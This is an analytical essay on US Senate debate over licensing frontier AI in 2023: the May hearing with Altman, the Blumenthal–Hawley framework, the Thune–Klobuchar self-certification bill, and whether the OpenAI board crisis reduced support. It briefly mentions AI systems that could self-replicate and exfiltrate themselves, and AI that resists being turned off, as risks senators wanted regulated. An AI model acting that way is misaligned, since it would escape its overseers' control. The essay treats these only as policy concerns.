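# Was US support for licensing frontier AI fading before the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023?

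## What licensing meant in 2023, and what happened at OpenAI

In 2023 the United States Congress considered whether companies should need government permission to build or release the most powerful AI systems. The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed it to a Senate panel. Senators of both parties welcomed it, but Congress never passed such a law.

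One popular explanation for the decline in support for licensing is the OpenAI board crisis. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and the press traced the decision to people who worry about AI's dangers. On this account, those people then lost standing in Washington, and support for licensing fell as a result. Two rival views are that support had already begun to fall by the autumn and that licensing never had more than a few backers. Choosing among these explanations requires the order of events and a strict definition of a licence, because some proposals that year used the word loosely and others offered something weaker in its place.

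### How a licence would have worked

A licensing regime requires developers to get a government permit before building or releasing certain AI models, and the government can refuse or revoke that permit. The models at issue in 2023 were mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones of their time. The usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

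Altman gave few details about his version of licensing. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that he wanted a US or global agency with the power to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He also wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape onto other computers.

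In a summary of the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury described two ways Altman thought an agency could decide who would need a license. It could sort systems by size, with heavier requirements for larger ones, or by capability, with the strictest rules for models able to manipulate people or help somebody create a new biological agent. Altman preferred capability. But a developer knows roughly how large a model will be before training it, while its capabilities only show up in testing, so a capability rule works only if somebody has already tested the model.

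Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, gave the fullest answer at the hearing on what an applicant would have to show. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a drug company may sell it. An AI developer would similarly have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms. The licensing agency would review the system before release and keep reviewing it afterwards.

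The best-known written outline came in September from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Licensing is the first of five points in the text Blumenthal's office published. It would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body could have audited applicants, and would have made each licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and a programme for reporting incidents. Licences would therefore have depended on how a company managed safety, somewhat like a bank's charter, rather than on a review of each product, as with the FDA's approval of drugs.

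The Blumenthal–Hawley framework left much of its licensing scheme undefined. Its heading calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence beneath it would have companies "register" with the oversight body, and the framework includes no procedure for refusing or revoking a licence. The senators presumably meant that the body could refuse a licence, since the licence had conditions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, observed that Congress would have to define the key elements of such a scheme before it could license AI developers properly.

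### The alternatives

Under a licensing regime, a company that has trained a model must apply to an agency and wait for a decision before releasing it. If the agency refuses, the company may not release the model.

Registration requires much less than licensing. The company tells the government that it has a model or is training one, and can release the model whatever officials think of the filing. If officials find something alarming in the filing, they need some other law to act on it.

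Self-certification falls between the two. The government writes standards, the company declares that its system meets them, and officials may check the declaration later. Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed this approach in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The Secretary of Commerce would set testing standards for AI in fields such as criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and the organisations deploying those systems would certify that they complied. They would also send the Secretary a report on the risks, but the Secretary could not use it to block a release. Only an intentional violation could lead to a ban. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the sponsors explicitly offered the bill as an alternative to licensing and argued that it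 would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation.

The last option was sector-by-sector regulation, with no AI regulator. A company deals with whichever agency already governs the use in question, such as the FDA for a model in a medical device or the banking regulators for one that decides on loans. No agency examines the model itself. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for something close to this on the same panel as Altman. She called it "precision regulation", and O'Brien quoted her as wanting rules for specific uses and "not regulating the technology itself". Federal agencies had by then promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

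Of these arrangements, only licensing lets the government block a model's release because the developer has failed to satisfy regulators. A senator who called for "an agency" was not necessarily asking for that power. Two days after Altman's testimony, for instance, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced a bill for a commission to regulate digital platforms. Pillsbury listed its aims as competition, consumer protection and the public interest, all of which an agency could pursue without licensing AI models.

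### What a bill needed to become law

A framework has no legal force, and a committee cannot send it to the floor until a senator introduces it as a bill. The Senate then refers the bill to the committee responsible for the subject, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to report the bill to the full Senate. Most bills never get that far. The majority leader, in 2023 the New York Democrat Chuck Schumer, largely decides which bills reach the floor, and opponents can usually hold up a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The House must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Democrats narrowly held the Senate in 2023 and Republicans held the House, so a licensing law would have needed votes from both parties.

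Even the Thune–Klobuchar bill, one of the milder proposals, failed to become law after winning committee approval. According to the bill-tracking service LegiScan's page on the act (2023), the committee voted to report it on 31 July 2024, more than eight months after its introduction. The U.S. Senate's reported text of the act (2024) is dated 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills died. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now describes the act as defunct.

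Two Senate committees mattered most. Licensing's main champions, Blumenthal and Hawley, were the chair and senior Republican of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Altman testified there in May, and the two senators wrote the framework. A subcommittee can publicise an idea very effectively, but the full committee has to vote before a bill moves. Thune and Klobuchar sat on the Commerce Committee, and their bill, the leading one for self-certification, went there. That committee covers science and technology policy as well as trade, and its members include the senators who oversee the Commerce Department's standards institute. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a law firm's notice of 7 September, placed the framework's release just ahead of AI hearings in both committees.

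Schumer doubted that ordinary hearings could keep pace with the technology. From September to December he ran nine closed meetings for senators, called the Insight Forums, with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended and what they discussed. The forums could not approve legislation, and when the last one ended, Rounds told reporters it was time for the committees to step in.

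### The OpenAI board crisis

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. On Thursday 16 November Sam Altman, the chief executive, appeared at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit for chief executives in San Francisco (O'Brien, 2023). The next day four of the board's six members removed him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) gave the reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for two days, and then Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, for two more, by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered Altman a job, and more than 500 of about 700 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening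 to follow him there unless the board resigned. OpenAI agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the news before 2 a.m. Washington time on the 22nd. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates his formal return to 29 November. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Bret Taylor set out a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to keep his seat.

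The old board had explained the dismissal so briefly that outsiders guessed at its motive. Many settled on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. On the Monday after the dismissal, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* described the directors' ties to the movement. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and her employer, CSET, had started with a $55 million grant from it. McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. The article assumed that the four directors "believed they were protecting humanity", and added that Open Philanthropy's money also paid for AI policy staff in several congressional offices, which gave anyone looking for one a link between OpenAI's board and Washington. The same day, Roberts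 (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the affair with the collapse of another founder's company a year earlier.

Even a sympathiser was shaken. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to groups linked to the movement, spoke of "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" in Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). His remark could support either side of the licensing debate, since a person who distrusts voluntary schemes may well want binding rules. Not everybody accepted the diagnosis, and a newsletter writer questioned it a day later in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*

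Later evidence fits the board's short statement better than it fits the theory of a safety revolt. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding deserves some caution, because a committee of the new board commissioned the review. But the directors who dismissed Altman have since given similar reasons under oath, in the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever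 had been considering the move for at least a year. He also raised safety, testifying that Altman's conduct did not help the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. None of these reasons had to do with government licensing. In November 2023, however, senators and their staff had only the board's statement and the press coverage to go on.

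By the time of the dismissal, six of the nine Insight Forums had already taken place, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill was two days old.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Altman proposes a licensing agency to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee | O'Brien |
| June | Schumer announces his plan for AI policy and promises the Insight Forums | Miller |
| 7 September | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework appears, with licensing as its first point | Akin Gump |
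| 13 September | First Insight Forum | Miller |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, a topic at the forums of 8 November | Miller |
| 15 November | Thune and Klobuchar introduce their self-certification bill | U.S. Senate |
| 16 November | Altman appears at the APEC summit for chief executives | O'Brien |
| 17 November | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | OpenAI |
| 21 November | OpenAI agrees to rehire Altman | OpenAI |
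| 29 November | Altman formally returns as chief executive; the seventh Insight Forum meets | Metz, Miller |
| 6 December | Last two Insight Forums, on "doomsday scenarios" and on national security | Miller |

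## Three accounts of why licensing lost ground

Licensing may have lost support because of the events at OpenAI (the crisis account), it may have lost support before Sam Altman's dismissal (the earlier-decline account), or it may never have had much support to lose (the narrow-support account). Hardly anyone has argued for any of these accounts in full. Most writers who come close to one were discussing something else, such as effective altruism, OpenAI's management or a rival bill, so each account is partly a reconstruction. The narrow-support account comes closest to having a named proponent.

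### The crisis account

On the morning of 17 November, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework was only ten weeks old, Schumer was still holding his forums, and Altman was still asking for rules on the most capable models. Then OpenAI's board dismissed him, reporters traced the decision to effective altruism, and within days the directors had lost the dispute. On this account, the crisis gave senators who had taken the movement's warnings seriously a reason to doubt its judgement. Licensing depended heavily on those warnings, because a government has little reason to require a permit for a product it does not consider dangerous.

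This argument depends on a link between the board and licensing, and some of the press drew one. The Free Press, a news and opinion site, described the crisis as a contest between two visions of the future. It placed effective altruists on the side that held AI "must be carefully managed through regulatory bodies". On 20 November, Fortune (2023) called effective altruism one of the loudest advocates of guardrails on AI.

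Semafor went further the next day and reported a "growing backlash against effective altruism" that extended to the movement's arguments about AI risk. It called this the movement's second crisis in a year, after the fall of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The reporter complained that safety advocates had cut themselves off from people with practical knowledge. For example, the advocates warned about AI-assisted bioterrorism but rarely drew on what specialists knew about handling biological threats. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup*, written the day Altman got his job back, suggested that the directors might have "kicked off a backlash against the AI ethics movement writ large". It added that the weekend had hardened the "effective accelerationists", who see government regulation and AI safety as obstacles to progress.

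Neither article mentions licensing or Congress, which is the weak point of the crisis account. A backlash in Silicon Valley could easily have had no effect on a senator from Connecticut. Semafor also cited a study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton, which found that many of the safety community's policy recommendations amounted to keeping self-regulation or no regulation at all. If the study was right, a defeat for that community would have hurt licensing less than the crisis account implies.

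Others drew the opposite lesson from the same events. If a company's own board could not restrain it, the case for outside control looked stronger. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios (2023) that he saw more need than ever for Congress "to establish some rules of the road". Brando Benifei, one of two members of the European Parliament leading the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, said the drama showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, 2023). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, told would-be regulators that meaningful self-regulation was an illusion.

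Some people in Washington expected the OpenAI crisis to change little. A Democratic staff member told Axios that Congress wrote policy about AI companies' products, regardless of who ran the companies, and that another company would become the next "poster child". Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reported that speakers on a 22 November panel still could not tell which approach to regulation Washington would choose.

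The crisis might also have hurt licensing for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Axios quoted Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, who thought Altman's message would sound different from inside Microsoft, which had just offered him a job. Anyone who already suspected that licences would protect the largest companies would have had more reason to think so. But Altman agreed to return to OpenAI that same day, so there was little time for this to have an effect.

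Later writers mostly put the turning point elsewhere. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), published in May, the week Sutskever left OpenAI, comes closest to making the crisis account in retrospect. It described the "boardroom showdown" as a brief challenge to Altman's control and concluded that people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible now controlled much of the industry's money. But that conclusion was about the industry, and the article reported that in Washington both those who feared catastrophe and those who worried about bias and misinformation kept "some footholds", while Congress was only beginning to discuss new legislation.

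Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the safety movement, dated the backlash to 2024 in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) and tied it to the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. She quotes what she wrote in December 2023, just after the crisis, that fears of extinction "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation" that year and that the campaign behind them might backfire the next. Although she wanted the movement to fail, she did not think in December that the OpenAI crisis had ended it.

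Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, has also written about the obstacles to regulation. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) blamed a feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" for holding back AI governance. Toner had an obvious interest in not blaming the board crisis, so her silence on it would prove little. But the article also remarked, nine months after the crisis, on how quickly fears of an AI catastrophe had become respectable, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the crisis discredited those fears.

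The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes "a total reversal in the US federal stance" alongside an aggressive campaign to present regulation as hostile to innovation. Such a campaign could have begun with the OpenAI affair, but it could equally have come from companies that never wanted licences. No named author appears to defend the full argument that Altman's dismissal led to the loss of support for licensing in Congress.

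### The earlier-decline account

The earlier-decline account places the loss of support in the six months between Altman's testimony and his dismissal. In May, senators were encountering a new technology and an executive who seemed unusually ready to accept rules. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal telling reporters after the hearing that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". By the autumn, senators had had time to hear the objections that compliance costs weigh more on start-ups than on OpenAI and that debating catastrophe leaves less time for the harm AI is already doing. They also had a milder option in the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which predated the dismissal.

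The best evidence that these objections had reached Congress is the Axios article of 21 November, which described attitudes from before Altman's dismissal. Some people in Washington had come to see licensing as an effort to entrench the big companies and shut out start-ups that could not afford to comply. Altman's talk of existential threats had also irritated some congressional offices, whose staff cared more about algorithmic bias, discrimination and jobs. Shortly before he was dismissed, Altman said on the *Hard Fork* podcast that he had "sort of become a villain" for asking the government to regulate only the most capable models, which he called "a hard message to get across".

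Press criticism of the safety movement's policy staff also began before the crisis. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including one in Blumenthal's office who had come straight from OpenAI.

No named author has made this argument about licensing itself, but Tyler Cowen, an economist and columnist, made a similar one about the safety movement in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), a reprint of his Bloomberg column. He wrote that the movement "probably peaked in March 2023", when well-known researchers and executives signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development, and that it died in May 2024. His evidence for its death included a guidance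 document from Schumer's working group, which favoured federal support for AI research and a lead over China. He did not mention Altman's dismissal. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), his blog post announcing the column, he added that the argument did not depend on any reading of the recent controversies at OpenAI, presumably meaning the events of that spring.

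Cowen's dates do not fit licensing very well. He put the movement's peak in March 2023, two months before Altman took his licensing proposal to the Senate, so licensing drew its widest attention after that peak. Either licensing did not rise and fall with the movement, or Cowen dated the peak too early. He had opposed the petition when it appeared, which may have inclined him to see its failure as the movement's turning point.

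The larger problem is that criticism in the autumn does not by itself show that support had declined. Evidence of a decline would have to show the same senators or companies supporting licensing more in May than in October. Altman's complaint that his message was hard to get across is consistent with a loss of support, but also with most of Washington never having accepted the proposal.

### The narrow-support account

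On the narrow-support account, observers in May mistook the attention licensing received for agreement. Altman was famous, the senators were polite to him, and a chief executive asking for regulation made a good story, but only a few senators, one company and a handful of experts supported licensing. IBM's witness, on the same panel as Altman, argued against regulating the technology itself.

Opponents organised quickly. In the week of the hearing, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* urged lawmakers to reject licensing. The group, which campaigns for smaller government, argued that licences would impose heavy compliance costs, reduce competition and help China catch up with the United States. It called the idea "Sam Altman's regulatory moat", an early version of the charge that Axios found circulating in Washington six months later. Understanding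 AI, a newsletter, was milder but said Altman's proposal "isn't ready for prime time".

The clearest statement of this account is *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It compared the Thune–Klobuchar bill with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework soon after the bill appeared. R Street called the framework the most extreme proposal in Congress and thought it "unlikely to generate widespread support", partly because many AI developers would oppose it. The Thune–Klobuchar bill already had four further sponsors on the Commerce Committee, two from each party (Roger Wicker, John Hickenlooper, Shelley Moore Capito and Ben Ray Luján), while the framework had only Blumenthal's and Hawley's names on it. R Street also thought Congress had so many competing AI proposals that it would struggle to pass any broad law soon. The article does not mention the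 OpenAI crisis.

R Street opposed licensing, so its forecast partly reflected what it hoped would happen. It preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and it worried that even the Thune–Klobuchar bill might turn the Commerce Department into a licensing authority in practice. It also complained that worst-case scenarios dominated the debate on Capitol Hill and had led to calls for sweeping rules, so a supporter of the crisis account could cite the same article as evidence that strong regulation still had momentum in November. Only its remarks on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework bear on how many people wanted licences.

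### Whose support, and for what

Each account can be right about some people and wrong about others. A senator can sponsor a licensing bill, hold a hearing on it or vote for it. A company can only endorse the idea, and it may do so because it expects to receive a licence while smaller rivals struggle. Advocacy groups can draft proposals and lend staff, but they need senators to take up their ideas. If effective altruists lost influence in November 2023, that would have hurt the advocates first. Senators who favoured licences because they distrusted large technology companies had no reason to change their minds.

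Altman's change of position on licensing doesn't show what happened to anyone else's support. He endorsed licensing in May 2023, but two years later, with another party in power, he told a Senate hearing that requiring prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). Some advocates moved the other way. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted to "establish a strict licensing regime", according to Weiss-Blatt's review. Counting Altman and the Center together as "supporters" would hide both changes, and neither one's position is evidence about votes in the Senate.

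Some people who wanted an AI agency opposed licences outright. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (February 2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive but proposed a dedicated regulator to write and enforce AI standards. Warner's call for rules of the road is also hard to count as support for licences, since registration or self-certification might have satisfied him.

### What each account predicts

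The accounts lead to different expectations about the record of 2023 and the months that followed.

| Evidence | If the crisis account is right | If the earlier-decline account is right | If the narrow-support account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings, May to November | Senators back licences as firmly in the autumn as in May | The same senators sound cooler by the autumn | The same few senators raise licensing each time |
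| Insight Forums | Interest holds through the first six and drops in the last three | Doubts grow from one forum to the next, beginning before the dismissal | Few participants ask for licences at any forum |
| Company statements | Companies endorse licensing until November, then retreat | Companies retreat over the summer and autumn | OpenAI has little company from the start |
| Bills | Work on a licensing bill stops after the dismissal | Senators turn to milder bills before the dismissal | No licensing proposal ever attracts many sponsors |
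| After 17 November | Support drops suddenly, and people cite the OpenAI affair | The existing decline continues at much the same pace | Little changes, and the same few backers carry on |

The table leaves out Congress's failure to pass a licensing law because all three accounts are consistent with it. Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology policy, including privacy and social media before AI, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), so even a licensing bill with forty sponsors might have failed. In July 2026 Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI safety law, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

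A drop in support after 17 November would not prove the crisis account either. The forums ended in December, an election year followed, and companies lobbied heavily in 2024, so support could have fallen that winter even without the crisis. The most persuasive evidence would be a senator or company that favoured licences in October, abandoned them by the new year and gave the dismissal as a reason. The equivalent for the earlier-decline account would be a backer of May's proposal who had moved to something weaker before 17 November. Such a move would also be consistent with licensing never having been popular, because a policy with only four or five serious backers could still lose one of them in September.

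## What senators said about licensing from May to November 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held three hearings on AI in the six months before Altman's dismissal, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Because the same two senators ran all three, the hearings are a good place to look for any decline in senators' interest in licences over the summer. They are weaker evidence about the Senate as a whole, since senators with no interest in AI could stay away.

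### The hearing of 16 May

Thirteen senators attended the first hearing, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Nine belonged to the subcommittee, and four were guests from the full committee: its chair, Richard Durbin of Illinois; its senior Republican, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina; and the Democrats Cory Booker of New Jersey and Peter Welch of Vermont. All the clear support for a licence or a new agency that morning came from these guests.

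Graham argued for licensing most directly. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and pressed the witnesses on whether AI tools should need a licence too. He concluded that Congress should "empower an agency that issues them a license and can take it away". That meets the strict definition of a licensing regime, since he wanted the agency to be able to put a company out of business. He lost patience with IBM's witness, who did not want a new agency, and told her he could not understand her position on what might be the most transformative technology ever.

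Near the end of the hearing, Welch said he had decided that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency", just as Congress had once needed commissions for the railroads and Wall Street. He agreed with Graham's comparison and said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent tests. But the agency he wanted would also have dealt with social media, privacy, bias and disinformation, and he left its exact powers for Congress to settle.

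Booker and Durbin asked for less. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and he got IBM's witness to accept that a specialised AI agency might be useful alongside the existing ones. He never asked for a licence, and he spent most of his time on the danger that a few companies would control the technology. Durbin said "I hope that we do" about creating a new agency, but he wondered how it could control AI from abroad and doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. He was most struck that large companies were pleading for regulation, citing IBM, though IBM's "precision regulation" was far from a licensing regime. Reporters could easily mistake this welcome for agreement with Altman.

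By a strict count, then, two senators backed licences in May and two more backed an agency without saying that it should issue them.

Hawley was the main doubter. He said an agency might work, but that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested that Congress create a federal right for anybody harmed by generative AI to sue the company. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps, for instance when somebody produces false information in bulk. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion. A licence can stop a harmful product before its release, while a court can usually only punish the company afterwards. But licensing by a captured agency could be worse than no licensing, because it would protect the companies that already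 hold licences.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't "envision or imagine right now" a licensing scheme that could cover such a vast technology. She noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. Altman answered that he wanted licences for much more powerful systems than those of 2023, and she agreed that such systems could do major harm. She also doubted IBM's alternative of regulating particular uses, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She ended by saying that any licensing scheme would need a lot of thought, so she was undecided rather than opposed.

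John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it anyway. When Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, Kennedy replied, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one." He then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job, and Kennedy asked whether anybody else would be qualified.

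Blumenthal, later the leading champion of licences, did not ask for them in his opening statement. He talked about testing, disclosure of known risks, access for researchers, bans on the most dangerous uses, and liability. Towards the end he gave the day's strongest warning against expecting too much from an agency. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures," he said, and he included the FDA among the agencies that had had failures. He also warned that rules can help big companies grow and keep others out. Still, he said in his closing remarks that Congress's slowness might be a reason to have a new agency.

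The other five senators took no position on licences. Chris Coons said that existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define which systems a law should cover. Amy Klobuchar asked mainly about elections and local news, Alex Padilla about languages other than English, and Marsha Blackburn about musicians' rights and privacy.

The transcript shows that senators heard most of the objections to licences during the May hearing. This conflicts with the earlier-decline account, in which they warmed to licences in May and heard the objections later. Welch asked the witnesses to name the perils of an agency. Altman said that American companies might fall behind China's and that small companies might be unable to bear the burden of compliance, and Marcus added regulatory capture. Senators may have taken these objections more seriously by the autumn.

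### The hearing of 25 July

Only five senators came to the second hearing, and none of the four guests from May was among them. The transcript, also from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Ossoff and Blackburn. Timing explains at least some of the drop from thirteen, which might otherwise look like a loss of interest. Blumenthal apologised for being late, saying he had got off a plane less than an hour earlier and that many others were flying back that day. The Judiciary Committee was also holding many hearings on AI, and this was its fifth of the year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

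Blumenthal now said, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency." He wanted it to write rules and to fund research on how to stop an AI system that resists being turned off. He then listed standards on which he thought the two parties were building agreement, starting with a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development. The others included testing and audits by outsiders or, preferably, by the new agency; legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare; and access to data for researchers. He did not mind what Congress called the new body, as long as it had money and real power to enforce the rules.

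Blumenthal gave several reasons that help explain the change. People in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him that AI was "scary". The witnesses' written testimony had discussed AI that helps make biological weapons, perhaps within two or three years, and even human extinction. A few days before the hearing, seven leading companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, which Blumenthal praised but called unspecific and unenforceable. In May he had called job losses his biggest nightmare. In July he still worried about jobs, but he also described a machine that might on its own create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply.

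If the events at OpenAI discredited warnings of catastrophe, Blumenthal had more to reconsider than most senators who favoured licences, because his case relied more on them. Graham had pointed to nuclear plants and ladders, products that the government already regulates or that people can already sue over, so his case didn't depend on warnings of extinction.

Two of the three witnesses asked for licences. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI methods, wanted people and organisations to need licences, which would require them to assess and reduce possible harm. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency, and wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. The third, Dario Amodei, who led the AI company Anthropic, wanted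 compulsory safety tests but did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them.

Hawley spent the hearing on subjects other than licensing. He was proudest of a bill that he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks before to let people sue AI companies. He asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned, and they agreed that press reports of at least 10 percent, for $300 million, sounded broadly correct. He described a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI as a dystopia. A press release from his office the next day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists his subjects as the role of big technology companies in smaller AI firms, the supply chain, and the movement of AI jobs abroad. When he asked the witnesses at the end for their one or two best recommendations, Russell said there was "no doubt"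 that the country would need an agency. Hawley thanked them all and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data.

Klobuchar and Blackburn wanted legislation but did not mention licences. Klobuchar warned that without quick action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. When he said no, she suggested that Congress would have to mandate a structure. She might have meant a privacy law, which she had wanted in May, or something stronger.

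Blumenthal had also adopted Hawley's main concern about agencies, telling the witnesses that agencies often become captives of the industries they oversee and that private lawsuits were a good check on this. This gave the two senators a way to agree, by combining the agency Blumenthal wanted with the right to sue that Hawley wanted.

### The hearing of 12 September

The framework that the two senators published on 7 September looks like that bargain, since it combines licences with a right to sue. In May, Hawley had expected any agency to end up serving the companies, so backing a proposal centred on one less than four months later was a considerable shift. He may have agreed because the framework kept his own remedy, lawsuits, though he might also have come to believe that they would be too slow.

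Five days later the subcommittee met again, this time to discuss the framework. The hearing centred on how Congress could write enforceable safeguards into law (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). The witnesses were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip-maker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. A second Senate subcommittee held its own AI hearing the same day, one day before Schumer's first Insight Forum (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

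The hearing covered much more than licences. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a memo on the hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists oversight and accountability first among the subjects, followed by labels for AI-generated content, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property. Each subject has its own supporters in the Senate, and most of them could get what they wanted from a law without licences. So a senator could praise the hearing, and even the framework, for its rules on children or elections without having a view on licensing.

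Still, on 12 September the subcommittee's chair and its senior Republican were promoting a licensing proposal together, which neither had done in May, so any decline in support over the summer did not extend to them.

### Which senators changed their positions

The table compares what senators first said with what they later said at the July hearing, put into a bill or framework, or stated in public before 17 November. It covers every senator who attended the May hearing, plus Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican on the Judiciary Committee who attended neither hearing.

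| Senator | First position | Latest position before 17 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | May: warns that an agency could easily fail | September: licences and an oversight body, in the framework | Towards licences |
| Hawley (R) | May: expects agencies to be captured, prefers lawsuits | September: licences and an oversight body, in the framework | Towards licences |
| Graham (R) | May: an agency that grants and revokes licences | July: a bill with Elizabeth Warren to license the largest online platforms | None |
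| Welch (D) | May: an agency, with licences for AI systems | May: a bill with Bennet for a commission on digital platforms | None |
| Durbin (D) | May: hopes for a US agency | Nothing later | None |
| Booker (D) | May: an agency alongside the existing ones | Nothing later | None |
| Hirono (D) | May: cannot yet picture a licensing scheme | Nothing later | None |
| Kennedy (R) | May: unsure about safety review before release | Nothing later | None |
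| Klobuchar (D) | May: no position | November: self-certification, in her bill with Thune | To a milder rule |
| Blackburn (R) | May: no position on licences, wants a privacy law | July: suggests that Congress must mandate a structure | None |
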